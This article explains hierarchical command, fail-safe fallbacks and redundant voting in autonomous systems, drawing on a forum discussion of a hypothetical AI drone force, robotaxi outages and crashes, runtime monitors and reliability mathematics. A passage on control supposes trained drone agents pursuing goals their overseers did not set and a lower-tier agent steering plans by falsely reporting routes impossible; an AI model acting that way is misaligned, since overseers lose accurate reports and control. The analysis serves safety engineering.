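# Hierarchical command and fail-safe redundancy in autonomous systems, and what they cost in resilience

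## What are hierarchical command and fail-safe redundancy?

Hierarchical command and fail-safe redundancy are two ways of organising an autonomous system, meaning a machine, a program or a group of them that acts without a person steering each move. In a command hierarchy, agents are arranged in tiers, and each tier takes orders from the one above and gives orders to the one below. The central authority, or centre, is the person, organisation or program at the top whose orders the agents are supposed to follow. Fail-safe redundancy combines two older engineering practices. When part of a fail-safe system breaks, the system enters a state that does little or no harm. A redundant system has duplicates of its important parts so that it can survive losing one. Robotaxi fleets, drone forces, spacecraft computers and teams of language-model agents all use some version of this design.

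### A drone force in three tiers

The pseudonymous writer lsusr gives an unusually explicit example in *Postmodern Warfare*, an essay posted to the internet forum LessWrong on 25 October 2021. lsusr's main argument for command by AI is that radio bandwidth is limited. Ground crews can fly a handful of Predator drones by remote control, lsusr writes, but 10,000 small aircraft facing an equal opponent would need to send back more sensor data than the radio spectrum can carry. The aircraft must therefore act autonomously, and lsusr expects computers to take over commanding them.

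In the discussion under the essay, a commenter who works on embedded systems (computers built into other machines) described how such a force might work. Nobody has built it, and the comment is not evidence of how it would perform, but it spells out choices that real systems often leave implicit.

At the lowest tier, an agent plans a route to a given spot on the battlefield and moves its machine there, or reports that it cannot because the way is blocked or the machine is too damaged. One tier up, an agent coordinates a small group of drones on a mission from a fixed list, such as clearing a building of enemy fighters. Above that, a third agent runs the whole battle, forming groups of suitable size and assigning them missions. Human generals, who are the centre of the hierarchy, work at this level. A general might draw a box over part of a city and order the battle agent to divide it up and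 clear every building inside. Any node that issues orders to other agents is a commander, including the agent in charge of a single building.

Upper agents send orders down the tiers and receive answers from below. They have no knowledge of perceiving a street, walking or ballistics, so they check with the tier below whether a proposed action is feasible. For example, if the battle agent plans for a group to enter a building from the rear, it sends the plan to the mission agent, which checks with the movement agents whether they can reach the back door. If they report that rubble blocks the alley, the battle agent tries another plan. This keeps each agent's job narrow, and the commenter expects the coordination to need little data apart from map updates, since every machine does its own seeing, moving and shooting.

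A critic in the thread, addressed as TLW, pointed out that the number of these queries can explode. In a sliding-block puzzle, whether one block can reach its place depends on where all the others are. If drones block one another in the same way and a commander has to ask about each move, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the force, and an enemy has good reason to cause such jams. The commenter proposes giving up the search for the best plan. The commander would instead make a limited number of informed guesses, discard those that the tier below reports as impossible, and choose the best of the rest. This limits the work but, as TLW noted, undercuts the commenter's claim that the drones would play a near-optimal game.

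A commander has to run on a vehicle that the enemy can hit, so the commenter's design keeps several copies of each commander. Many vehicles carry a copy of the agent they need and a copy of the agent one tier up. Every copy is deterministic, so copies given the same input and random seed produce the same orders. In each short time step, called a frame, three to five copies of a commander broadcast their orders to the drones below them. The orders should match, but if they differ, the drones follow the majority. The force therefore loses no capability, even for a single frame, when a shot destroys one commander.

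Duplicating a part or function in this way is called redundancy. Without it, the commander would be a single point of failure, a component whose loss stops the whole system. A quorum is the number of nodes that must agree before an order counts; a strict majority of five commanders is three. The commenter never specifies the quorum. On TLW's reading, a drone follows the majority of whichever commanders it can hear, which causes trouble once the commanders have different information.

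A destroyed commander falls silent. Engineers call this a crash fault, and it is the easy case to handle. A damaged or hacked commander might instead order half of the drones to advance and the other half to hold. This is a Byzantine fault, in which a component gives wrong or conflicting information to different recipients. The name comes from a puzzle about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan by messenger when some of them may be traitors.

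Jamming or terrain can also cause a partition, a break in communication that divides the force into groups unable to reach each other. A drone would notice when orders stopped arriving, so the steady broadcast also serves as a heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence indicates that contact is lost. The commenter's rule is that the machines then keep their last orders and fight on for a while, alone or in a smaller group. That amounts to pre-delegated authority, which is permission given in advance to act without new orders under stated conditions. The commenter states few conditions here. The commenter grants that a large network with frequent losses of contact would need orders that limit the autonomy of ever smaller groups, but does not say what such orders would look like.

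### Orders, failures and copies

The drone force combines three design choices: who may give orders, what happens when something fails, and how many copies exist. A designer can change any one of them without changing the other two, though people often confuse them.

The five commanders, each on its own vehicle, all run the same program on the same input, and authority stays with the generals, so the force is centralised even though it has no single headquarters. The vote catches a copy that has malfunctioned, but not a wrong order. If a general draws the box over the wrong district, all five copies will broadcast the mistake.

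The number of copies also doesn't determine what a system does once a failure gets through. A train with a dead-man's handle may have only one driver, but the brakes come on if the driver lets go. This design is fail-safe even though it has no redundancy at the controls. Being stopped is the train's safe state, the condition a fail-safe system falls back to. An airliner can't safely stop in mid-air, so its designers make the flight controls fail-operational, meaning able to keep working after a failure.

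By these definitions, the drone force is fail-operational and has no safe state. A drone that loses its commanders keeps fighting, and the commenter assumes that damaged robots will not stop. Another reader of the essay worried about this kind of omission. Human soldiers stop fighting when fear makes them run away, the reader argued, but military leaders might design AI with no provision for de-escalation, which the reader thought very likely to lead to nuclear war. That forecast is a leap, but the design does lack a rule for stopping. A designer could keep the tiers and the five commanders but replace the last-orders rule with one that makes a drone lock its weapons and return to base when it loses contact. The force would then be fail-safe, but an enemy could send it home by jamming its communications.

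### Robustness and resilience

Robustness is the ability to keep working under disturbances the designer foresaw. Resilience is the broader ability to keep or recover function after damage, including damage nobody foresaw. The spare commanders make the drone force robust against shelling because the designer planned for a shell hitting a commander. They help little against a bug in the commander program, since every copy has the same bug. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several duplicates at once.

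TLW mainly worried about this kind of failure. A planner can allow for losing 10% of the drones on average, but not for one silly bug that loses all the critical positions at once. Both kinds of failure can have the same average loss. Suppose each of 1,000 drones fails in a battle with probability 0.1, independently of the rest. The expected loss is 100 drones, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5, and a loss of more than 150 will practically never occur. Now suppose instead that the drones share a bug that disables all of them, and that the enemy has a 0.1 probability of triggering it in each battle. The expected loss is still 100 drones per battle, but on average the force loses all 1,000 in one battle out of ten.

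The commenter answered that engineers can patch the bug, review the records of the battle and pass what they learn to the next set of drones. This is a claim about resilience, because it concerns recovering function after a loss. TLW replied that if the enemy takes out half of a previously evenly matched force, the patch may arrive after the war has been lost. A measure of resilience therefore has to include how fast function returns, as well as how much.

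TLW also mentioned OpenAI's program that beat professional players of the video game Dota 2. Another team won ten games against it, with far less publicity. The commenter fairly objected that the program was a research prototype and nobody could expect it to play flawlessly. Still, this shows that a system can beat very strong opponents and keep losing to one that has found its weakness.

### The same choices in other systems

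In a robotaxi fleet, the operating company is the centre. Each car drives itself but can request advice from a remote human helper when it can't interpret a scene, such as a street half closed by roadworks. After a serious failure, the car pulls over or stops. This is a safe state for its passenger, but the cars obstruct traffic if many stop at once. Each car also carries duplicates of parts such as brakes and steering so that it can at least reach the kerb.

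A spacecraft with several flight computers takes its flight plan from mission control or its crew, and the computers work out how to carry it out. Four of the Space Shuttle's five computers ran identical software during the critical phases of flight and compared results, while the fifth held a separately written backup program. During launch the computers have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a fault, because a rocket that stops steering breaks up or crashes. A probe coasting between planets can usually enter a safe state instead, pointing its solar panels at the Sun and waiting for instructions. In the drone thread, TLW objected that even the Shuttle's carefully wired computers had suffered Byzantine faults, and the commenter replied that SpaceX already relies on agreement among redundant computers.

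The design has also spread to software built on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that can write, reason in words and operate other software. An orchestrator is a language-model agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to worker agents and combines their results. If a user asks for a comparison of five battery manufacturers, the orchestrator might write a brief for each company, send the briefs to five workers that search and read in parallel, check their results and assemble one report. The user is the centre, and the orchestrator is a commander that gives orders in ordinary language, which a worker can misread more easily than an order from the drone force's fixed list of missions.

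When a worker fails, the orchestrator can retry, give the job to another worker, or stop and ask the user. A developer can also have several workers do the same job and take the majority answer, although workers that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Most such teams have only one orchestrator, so it is a single point of failure.

### Two disputes

People disagree about whether this design delivers the control it promises, and about what it costs.

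The dispute over control concerns independent goal pursuit, which is when an agent pursues goals that its central authority did not set or would not approve. The design of the drone force appears to rule this out, because the central authority sets all the goals. Each drone uses its sensors to build a picture of its surroundings, lists possible actions, scores them and carries out the one with the highest score. The score weighs expected losses against how far the action is expected to advance the mission and fulfil orders. The drone excludes forbidden actions, and if its weapons are disabled, it does not plan to use them.

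The commenter's own description gives reasons for doubt. Engineers would train the two lower tiers rather than write their behaviour line by line, using what the commenter puts at millions of years of simulated combat in total. The commenter admits that nobody knows what the result would look like, but suspects it would include "various unfair strategies". Orders and permissions constrain such an agent only where somebody thought to write them. The feasibility query also gives the lower tiers an influence that the chart of command doesn't show. An upper agent that cannot perceive the street has to rely on their answers, so a movement agent can change the plan without disobeying an order if it wrongly reports a route as impossible.

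Harmful obedience is a separate problem. The commenter says the drones would fire through civilians if human operators set a target's value high enough. In that case the drones would be pursuing the centre's goal, so a tighter hierarchy would not prevent the harm.

The other dispute is over whether the safeguards make the system easier to disable. In *Postmodern Warfare*, lsusr concedes that a centralised force breaks down entirely if critical systems fail unexpectedly or fall to an attacker, but thinks the advantages are worth the risk and that fault-tolerant architectures can reduce it. A more pessimistic reader pointed to the 1960s, when armies got better radios and commanders, some of them in helicopters, used them to tighten control over their units. The reader expected new technology to produce the same rigidity and the same exposure to sudden collapse.

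Each safeguard in the drone force also gives an enemy a way to attack it. Anyone who can fake a failure may be able to trigger the fail-safe rule for it. Identical copies share the same bugs, and each vehicle that carries a commander's program is another from which a captor might extract it. Removing the safeguards would not solve the problem, because one lucky shot would disable a force that had a single commander and no rule for lost contact.

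The commenter eventually agreed that all of TLW's objections were correct but said they were not sufficient, because the machines still have their last orders when the commanders fail. The commenter also conceded that making the software withstand lost links and broken-up groups would take years of work on the architecture and testing. TLW called voting among redundant computers a fairly decent approach as long as simultaneous failures are rare and nobody is trying to cause them. Spacecraft come close to meeting both conditions, but a drone force faces an opponent who is trying to cause such failures.

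## What should an agent do when it loses contact with the centre?

The imagined drones in the LessWrong discussion keep fighting under their last orders when they lose contact with their commanders. A designer has at least four other options: the agent could stop at once, move to a safe place and stop, return to base, or act under pre-delegated authority. Whether any of these is safe depends on where the agent is when the link fails, which the designer doesn't know when writing the rule.

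### Five fallbacks and what they assume

Stopping at once requires only working brakes, but whether it is safe depends on where the machine stops. A warehouse robot that stops in an aisle is a nuisance. A car that stops on an expressway is safe only if the drivers behind see it in time, and a car that stops on a level crossing is unsafe. A drone with rotors can hover, but only until its battery runs down.

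To move to a safe place and stop, the agent needs such a place within reach and a clear path to it, and it has to perceive both correctly. It also has to perceive the space right beside and beneath it, where its sensors may have blind spots. This fallback therefore relies on perception, which may have just failed.

Returning to base requires an open route, enough fuel or charge, and navigation that works without the centre. It fails when the cause of the lost link also affects the journey home, for instance when an enemy jams both a drone's radio link and the satellite signals it uses to navigate. The base must also have room for every agent that returns.

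An agent can safely continue its last order for as long as the order remains right, which requires its surroundings to change little during the silence. Under United States rules, for example, a pilot who loses radio contact while flying on instruments in cloud keeps to the last assigned route. Controllers know the rule, so they can predict what the aircraft will do and keep others out of its way. An order to clear a building becomes outdated much faster, because the people inside can move.

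Pre-delegated authority helps when neither stopping nor carrying on is acceptable. The agent must be able to tell from its own sensors that the conditions for the permission hold, and a mistake must be tolerable because nobody is there to correct it. For example, a robotaxi may be allowed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where all vehicles stop and take turns crossing. Armed forces write far more consequential permissions for units cut off from command.

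Designers often combine several fallbacks, each for a more serious fault than the last. Cruise, the former robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, used five for faults inside the car. They became public when Cruise filed an outside engineering firm's analysis with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services (Cruise, 2024). After a harmless fault, the car finishes its shift. After a more serious one, it completes its current trip under stricter limits and drives back for repair. The third fallback is to pull over at the roadside. If the main driving system partly fails, a secondary system slows the car gradually while steering it out of high-risk areas such as intersections. If the main system fails completely, the car stops quickly in its lane.

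An agent that loses contact can use the same kind of ladder, with the rung chosen by how long it has been out of contact. But Cruise's ladder is based only on what the car can still do, not on where it is, and stopping in lane can be harmless on one street and deadly on another.

### Watchdogs and runtime monitors

An agent needs a reliable way to detect that something has gone wrong. The simplest is a watchdog timer, a countdown that runs on separate hardware and that the monitored program must reset at regular intervals. If the program hangs, the countdown reaches zero, and the hardware restarts the computer or puts the machine into its safe state. To detect lost contact, a designer has each heartbeat signal from the centre reset the countdown instead.

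A watchdog detects only missing signals. It will not catch a program that computes nonsense but resets the timer on time, or a control room whose server sends a heartbeat every second while the staff are an hour behind with their work.

In a simplex architecture, a complex controller, which may be a trained neural network, normally runs the machine, and a much simpler one stands by. Engineers work out in advance the set of states from which the simple controller is certain to reach the safe state. At every step, a runtime monitor predicts where the complex controller's next command would take the machine. If the predicted state is in that set, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, it hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still reach the safe state.

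Suppose the simple controller can only brake in a straight line, at 6 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 20 metres per second then needs 20² / (2 × 6), or about 33.3 metres, to stop. The monitor checks every tenth of a second, during which the car moves 2 metres. If a stationary obstacle is 36 metres ahead, the monitor lets the complex controller continue, because the car will still have 34 metres at the next check. At 34 metres the monitor has to intervene, because by the following check the car would have only 32.

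This design is attractive because engineers don't have to prove anything about the neural network. They verify the monitor and the simple controller, which are small enough to analyse fully, and the complex controller can do anything inside the safe set. But the proof assumes that the obstacle really is 34 metres away. If the sensors have missed it, the monitor will approve a fatal command, and so will several voting monitors if they all share the same sensors.

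### How long should an agent wait?

A missed heartbeat may mean that the centre has gone, or only that one radio packet was lost. An agent that reacts too quickly stops unnecessarily, and one that waits too long keeps moving without supervision.

Suppose the centre sends each agent one heartbeat a second, and each heartbeat has an independent 1% chance of getting lost. The chance of losing three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. A fleet of 1,000 agents working around the clock is sent 1,000 × 86,400, or 86.4 million, heartbeats a day. If each agent stops after three misses in a row, the fleet makes about 86 false stops a day. If each waits for five, the chance falls to 0.01⁵, and the fleet makes about one false stop every 116 days. But when the loss is real, an agent that waits for five misses moves unsupervised for two more seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres.

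That advantage depends entirely on heartbeats being lost independently, but real losses come in bursts. When a car enters a tunnel, or a lorry parks between a robot and its antenna, every heartbeat is lost until the car comes out or the lorry moves.

Suppose the overall loss rate is still 1%, but once one heartbeat is lost, the next is lost with probability 0.9. The average burst then lasts ten seconds, and the fleet suffers 86,400 bursts a day. Of these, 0.9², or 81%, last for at least three heartbeats, which causes about 70,000 false stops. Waiting for five misses only reduces that to about 57,000. To get one false stop a day, the agents would have to wait for 109 misses, or nearly two minutes. A designer who knows the average loss rate but not the typical length of a burst can therefore misjudge the number of false stops by a factor of several hundred under the three-miss rule, or several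 million under the five-miss rule.

A staged response eases the trade-off. An agent might slow down after three misses, leave the fast lane after ten and park after sixty. The early steps cause little disruption if the alarm is false, so the agent can take them soon.

Many agents can also lose contact at the same moment. The 86 false stops in the first calculation are spread across the day, and each involves a single car at the kerb. If a mobile network or a company's server fails, every car misses the same heartbeats and reaches its limit within a few seconds of the others. A longer timeout doesn't help if the outage lasts half an hour. The cars' behaviour when the time runs out matters much more.

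### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

A stoppage in Wuhan, China, may have been a case of this kind. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, began to stall on the city's roads at 8:57 p.m. on a Tuesday. The service has more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan. Reuters (2026) reported the next day that local police attributed the outage to a "system failure" and that a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected.

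*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes one passenger's journey that normally took 20 minutes but lasted nearly two hours. His car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of a ring road, and customer service didn't answer his calls. After about half an hour, a recorded voice in the car blamed a "network issue". He could have opened the doors but stayed inside because of the passing traffic. Police knew of no injuries, though videos online showed other cars rear-ending stalled robotaxis.

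Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that because the cars stopped simultaneously, the cause was more likely a breakdown in communication with Baidu's servers than a fault in the driving software. Baidu had made no public statement when Wang's article appeared, and Reuters reported that the cause was still under investigation.

If Zhu is right, each car did roughly what a cautious designer might want from a single car that has lost its link. Zhu criticised the choice of fallback, since ideally the cars would have pulled over to the roadside. The passenger's account suggests that his car, at least, could have done so, because it was still able to drive off the main carriageway once the in-car emergency service responded. It may have lacked permission to move without the centre, or a rule for finding a safe place, but we can't tell which from one passenger's account.

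### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

An agent can also lose contact with the centre while its link still works, if the centre is too busy to answer. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off the traffic lights. The robotaxi company Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car would occasionally ask a remote human helper to confirm that crossing was the safest choice. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

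This time, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but their requests for confirmation spiked. This created a backlog, and cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service and directed the cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back to their depots in waves.

In a later filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. The company at first refused to disclose the number, calling it a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded it for that, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. A Waymo spokesperson told the site that just over 800 of its cars had entered the blackout zone between noon and 11 p.m., which works out to about two long stops per car. Accounts that report more than 1,500 stalled cars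 therefore appear to be mistaken.

In more than 96% of the cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. That leaves at most 63 that people had to retrieve, consistent with the 62 manual retrievals a spokesperson confirmed to KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). Nearly all the cars were in working order. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no sign of a software fault in the cars.

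Standing still caused harm, however. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority found that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. The city's emergency dispatchers, who could have told Waymo which cars to move first, called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

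### A model of the queue

A small model with invented numbers shows how a help desk that copes easily on normal days can fail within minutes. In the model, 800 cars share ten helpers who each clear one request a minute, so the desk can handle 600 requests an hour.

On a normal day, each car needs help once every two hours, which makes 400 requests an hour. The helpers are busy two thirds of the time. If requests arrive at random, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about three seconds.

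When the lights go out, each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving. With all 800 cars moving, 80 requests arrive every minute, but the helpers can clear only ten. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue stops growing once the helpers release cars as fast as new ones stop. Each car then repeats a cycle of ten minutes of driving, W minutes of waiting and one minute of help, and ten cars complete the cycle every minute. So 800 = 10 × (10 + W + 1), which gives W = 69. Each car stands for 70 minutes after every ten minutes of driving, so only 100 of the 800 cars are moving at any moment.

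The collapse is also quick. Ten minutes after the lights go out, about 440 cars have stopped.

Modest improvements hardly help once the desk is this far over its limit. If the cars needed help half as often, after every 20 minutes of driving, the wait would still be 59 minutes. With twice as many helpers instead, it would be 29 minutes. The queue disappears only when there are about 73 helpers, or when each car needs help no more than once in about 79 minutes of driving. Just below that limit the desk appears to work well, so an operator gets little warning on ordinary days.

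Nobody outside Waymo can fit the model to the real blackout because, as SFCTA notes, the company declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic. Waymo did tell the hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants, and KQED puts its fleet at about 3,000 cars across the country. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said that the company analyses demand and can add assistants to match, but on 20 December it evidently didn't do so fast enough.

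Three remedies follow from the model: more helpers, fewer requests, and a better fallback for a car whose request goes unanswered. Waymo has worked on the first two. It told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, though it wouldn't say by how much, and that it now sorts operational problems by urgency. Its main change was a fleet-wide software update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark intersections "more decisively", which in effect increases their pre-delegated authority.

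Waymo pointed out at the hearing that its cars had crossed the 7,000 dark signals without incident. This is encouraging for the update's safety, but the sample is favourable because it includes only crossings where the software was confident or a helper had confirmed the choice. The update matters most at crossings where a car used to ask for confirmation, and there is little evidence from that evening of how the cars would have managed those alone.

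The third remedy could matter most when the first two fall short. A car could treat a request unanswered for a minute or two as lost contact, and move out of the intersection to a place where it blocks nobody. Waymo ordered something similar for the whole fleet when it suspended service, but only after the jam had formed. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, told the hearing that Waymo hadn't paused earlier because its protocol was to let riders reach their destinations.

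### When the fallback does the harm

Pulling over without waiting for help has its own dangers, as a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

This second movement was a programmed fallback. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic, depending among other things on where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Here the software classified the impact as a side collision and commanded a pullover.

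The engineering analysis in the Cruise filing traces how that happened. Just before the impact, the body of the car hid all but the pedestrian's raised leg from its laser sensors. The software placed her beside the car, when she was in front of it. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision counted as less severe and triggered a manoeuvre called an "outermost lane stop". The car was already in the outermost lane, but it moved anyway because its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place.

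A different fallback ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, causing one wheel to turn out of step with the others. The software treated the mismatch as a fault and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), the car might have continued for up to 100 feet without that check. A crude comparison of wheel speeds limited the harm, although the software never recognised that a person was under the car.

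More broadly, Koopman objects to the industry's term for the safe state, "minimal risk condition". He points out that it only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal. He also argues that the car should not have moved again without at least an override from the remote assistance centre. The car waited about a twentieth of a second before moving again. The remote staff were connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over.

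So Cruise's car should have waited for the centre, but many of Waymo's would have done better to proceed without it. A car that has just hit someone loses little by standing still, even for five minutes, and may do terrible harm by moving. A car waiting at a dark intersection blocks more traffic with every minute, and it can usually detect whether the way is clear. A single rule for both situations will be wrong in one of them. A rule that distinguishes them depends on the car's perception, and Cruise's software, which had such a rule, misjudged the collision.

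Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its systems. It reported that with the update, the car would have stayed where it was on 2 October. The company estimated that with the old version, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles before the crash, so ordinary road testing was unlikely to have revealed the flaw by that point.

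### What the law requires

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, updated its rules on 28 April 2026. Companies must now answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials may issue electronic orders that close an area to autonomous vehicles, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The fleet then has two minutes to leave, the trade publication CCJ reports in *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026.

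These rules address much of what went wrong between Waymo and the city's dispatchers, though they didn't originate with the blackout. KQED traces the 30-second limit to a 2024 state law. The rules do less for a car that has lost contact. An order to leave an area within two minutes reaches the cars through the company's systems, so it works only if the company can still reach its cars. In an outage like the one Zhu suspects in Wuhan, the cars in the closed area might never receive the order. The 30-second limit applies to calls from first responders, not to a car waiting for a helper's confirmation. Missy Cummings, who studies autonomous systems at George Mason University, argued after the blackout that regulators should also control how companies use remote assistance, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports.

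The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses the problem more generally, through duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene or interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings them to a halt in a safe state. This applies as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise in their surroundings. Providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, but the Act doesn't require redundancy.

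Neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in the electricity supply, and the later one is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

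Even then, the two articles will not bind most of the systems discussed so far. The Act exempts military systems. Cars fall under separate vehicle approval rules, and the EU only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes those. Articles 14 and 15 apply most clearly to something like a program that balances an electricity grid. If an operator presses the stop button, another controller has to take over at once, because the grid can't pause. The provider would have to make the system fail-operational so that pressing the button leads to a safe state.

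## How much reliability do duplicate components add?

A backup of the kind the EU's AI Act mentions helps only if it still works when the original has failed. Designers usually know much less about how likely that is than about how reliable each part is on its own.

### Three units and a vote

Suppose a system has three units and follows the majority. Each unit works with probability R, independently of the other two. The system works if at least two units work. All three work with probability R³. Exactly two work with probability 3R²(1 − R), since any one of the three can be the one that fails. The system's reliability is therefore R³ + 3R²(1 − R), or 3R² − 2R³.

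If each unit fails 1% of the time, the system fails about 0.03% of the time, or once in about 3,400 uses instead of once in 100.

At R = 0.5, the trio is no more reliable than a single unit, and below that it is less reliable. This matters for machines that nobody can repair, because R falls over time. If each unit fails at a constant rate, the trio is much more reliable at first, but its average life is only five sixths of a single unit's. It stops working at the second failure, because the one remaining good unit is not a majority. Plain majority voting therefore suits a rocket launch better than a ten-year mission, unless the computers can identify and exclude failed units.

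The formula leaves out failures in whatever counts the votes. If a single circuit counts them and fails 0.1% of the time, it causes more than three times as many failures as the units do. In the imagined drone force, each drone counts the commanders' votes for itself, so a faulty counter misleads only one drone. The formula also assumes that working units agree, but they may not if they receive inconsistent inputs.

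### Failures that strike every copy

Now suppose that 10% of each unit's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once, such as a flood or a bug in shared software. Reliability engineers call this fraction the beta factor. The shared cause disables the system 0.1% of the time. Each unit's other failures occur 0.9% of the time and remain independent, so the voting formula gives a system failure rate of about 0.024% for them. The total is about 0.12%, four times the rate without shared causes.

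Extra copies can reduce only the 0.024% from independent failures. Five units with a majority vote cut that to 0.0007%, which leaves the total just above 0.1%, and no number of copies brings the total below 0.1%. Halving the beta factor lowers the total to about 0.08% with only three units.

United Airlines Flight 232 had an accident of this kind in 1989. The DC-10 had three separate hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces. A fan disc in the tail engine burst, and the fragments cut the lines of all three. The crew steered with engine thrust alone and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, where 112 of the 296 people aboard died. A fourth line through the same part of the tail would probably have been cut too. The manufacturer instead added a valve that stops one of the systems from draining if its lines break there.

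### Duplicate monitors

A safety monitor can fail by missing a danger or by stopping the system unnecessarily. With several monitors, the designer has to decide how many must raise an alarm before the system stops. For example, three independent monitors might each miss 10% of dangers and raise a false alarm in 2% of safe situations.

| Rule for stopping | Dangers missed | False stops |
|---|---|---|
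| One monitor alone | 10% | 2% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.0008% |

If any one of the three monitors can stop the system, a danger gets through only when all three miss it (probability 0.1³), but a false alarm from any of them causes a stop (1 − 0.98³). If two must agree, the voting formula applies to both kinds of error. The two-monitor rule produces fewer missed dangers and fewer false alarms than a single monitor, but it misses 28 times as many dangers as the any-one rule.

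Safe situations usually far outnumber dangerous ones, so the false stops add up. Suppose the monitors make a million checks, of which 1,000 involve a real danger. Under the two-of-three rule, they miss 28 dangers and cause about 1,200 false stops. Under the any-one rule, they miss one danger and cause about 58,700 false stops. Switching to the any-one rule therefore adds about 2,100 false stops for each additional danger caught, which may be acceptable for a warehouse robot but is too many for a car on an expressway.

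A shared blind spot hurts the any-one rule most. If a tenth of each monitor's misses are shared by all three, perhaps because they use the same camera, the rule misses 1.07% of dangers instead of 0.1%. The designer still has to accept the false stops but gets much less protection.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Designers can try to avoid shared bugs by having separate teams write separate programs, as NASA did for the Space Shuttle's backup computer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

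Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 random acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

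Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two cases in which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, at least two would have failed together in only about 126 cases.

Voting still helped. The published counts are enough to calculate how every possible team of three programs would have done. On average, at least two of the three failed in about 37 of the million cases, while a single program failed in about 700. A vote would therefore have made failures about 19 times rarer, compared with more than 600 times rarer if the programs had failed independently.

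Programmers who never talk to each other can still produce programs that fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked out the mathematics in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. The chance that two separately written programs both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ. If θ is 1% for every input, two programs fail together 0.01% of the time. If θ is 50% for 2% of the inputs and zero for the rest, the average is still 1%, but two programs fail together 0.5% of the time, 50 times as often.

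Supporters of multiversion programming objected that the programmers were students and that a more disciplined process would have removed many of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in 1990 that they had tested only whether designers may assume that versions fail independently. They had warned from the start that their numbers came from a single application. Professional teams may make fewer errors, but the remaining errors would probably occur mostly on the hardest inputs, so Eckhardt and Lee's argument would still apply.

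### Can an extra copy reduce safety?

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper on guard forces at nuclear sites, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argues that added redundancy can make a system less safe in three ways. A new component can bring down the whole system, as when an extra guard is an insider who helps thieves. People may work less carefully when they know someone else is also checking. Managers may treat the added safety as a reason to take greater risks.

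Adding a duplicate component can make a system less reliable. Suppose a system needs only one working unit, and each unit has a 1% chance of failing without harming the others and a 0.01% chance of failing so violently that it destroys them all. The system then fails about 1% of the time with one unit and about 0.03% of the time with two. A third unit doesn't help, because the added risk of a violent failure cancels the benefit, and a fourth raises the failure rate to 0.04%.

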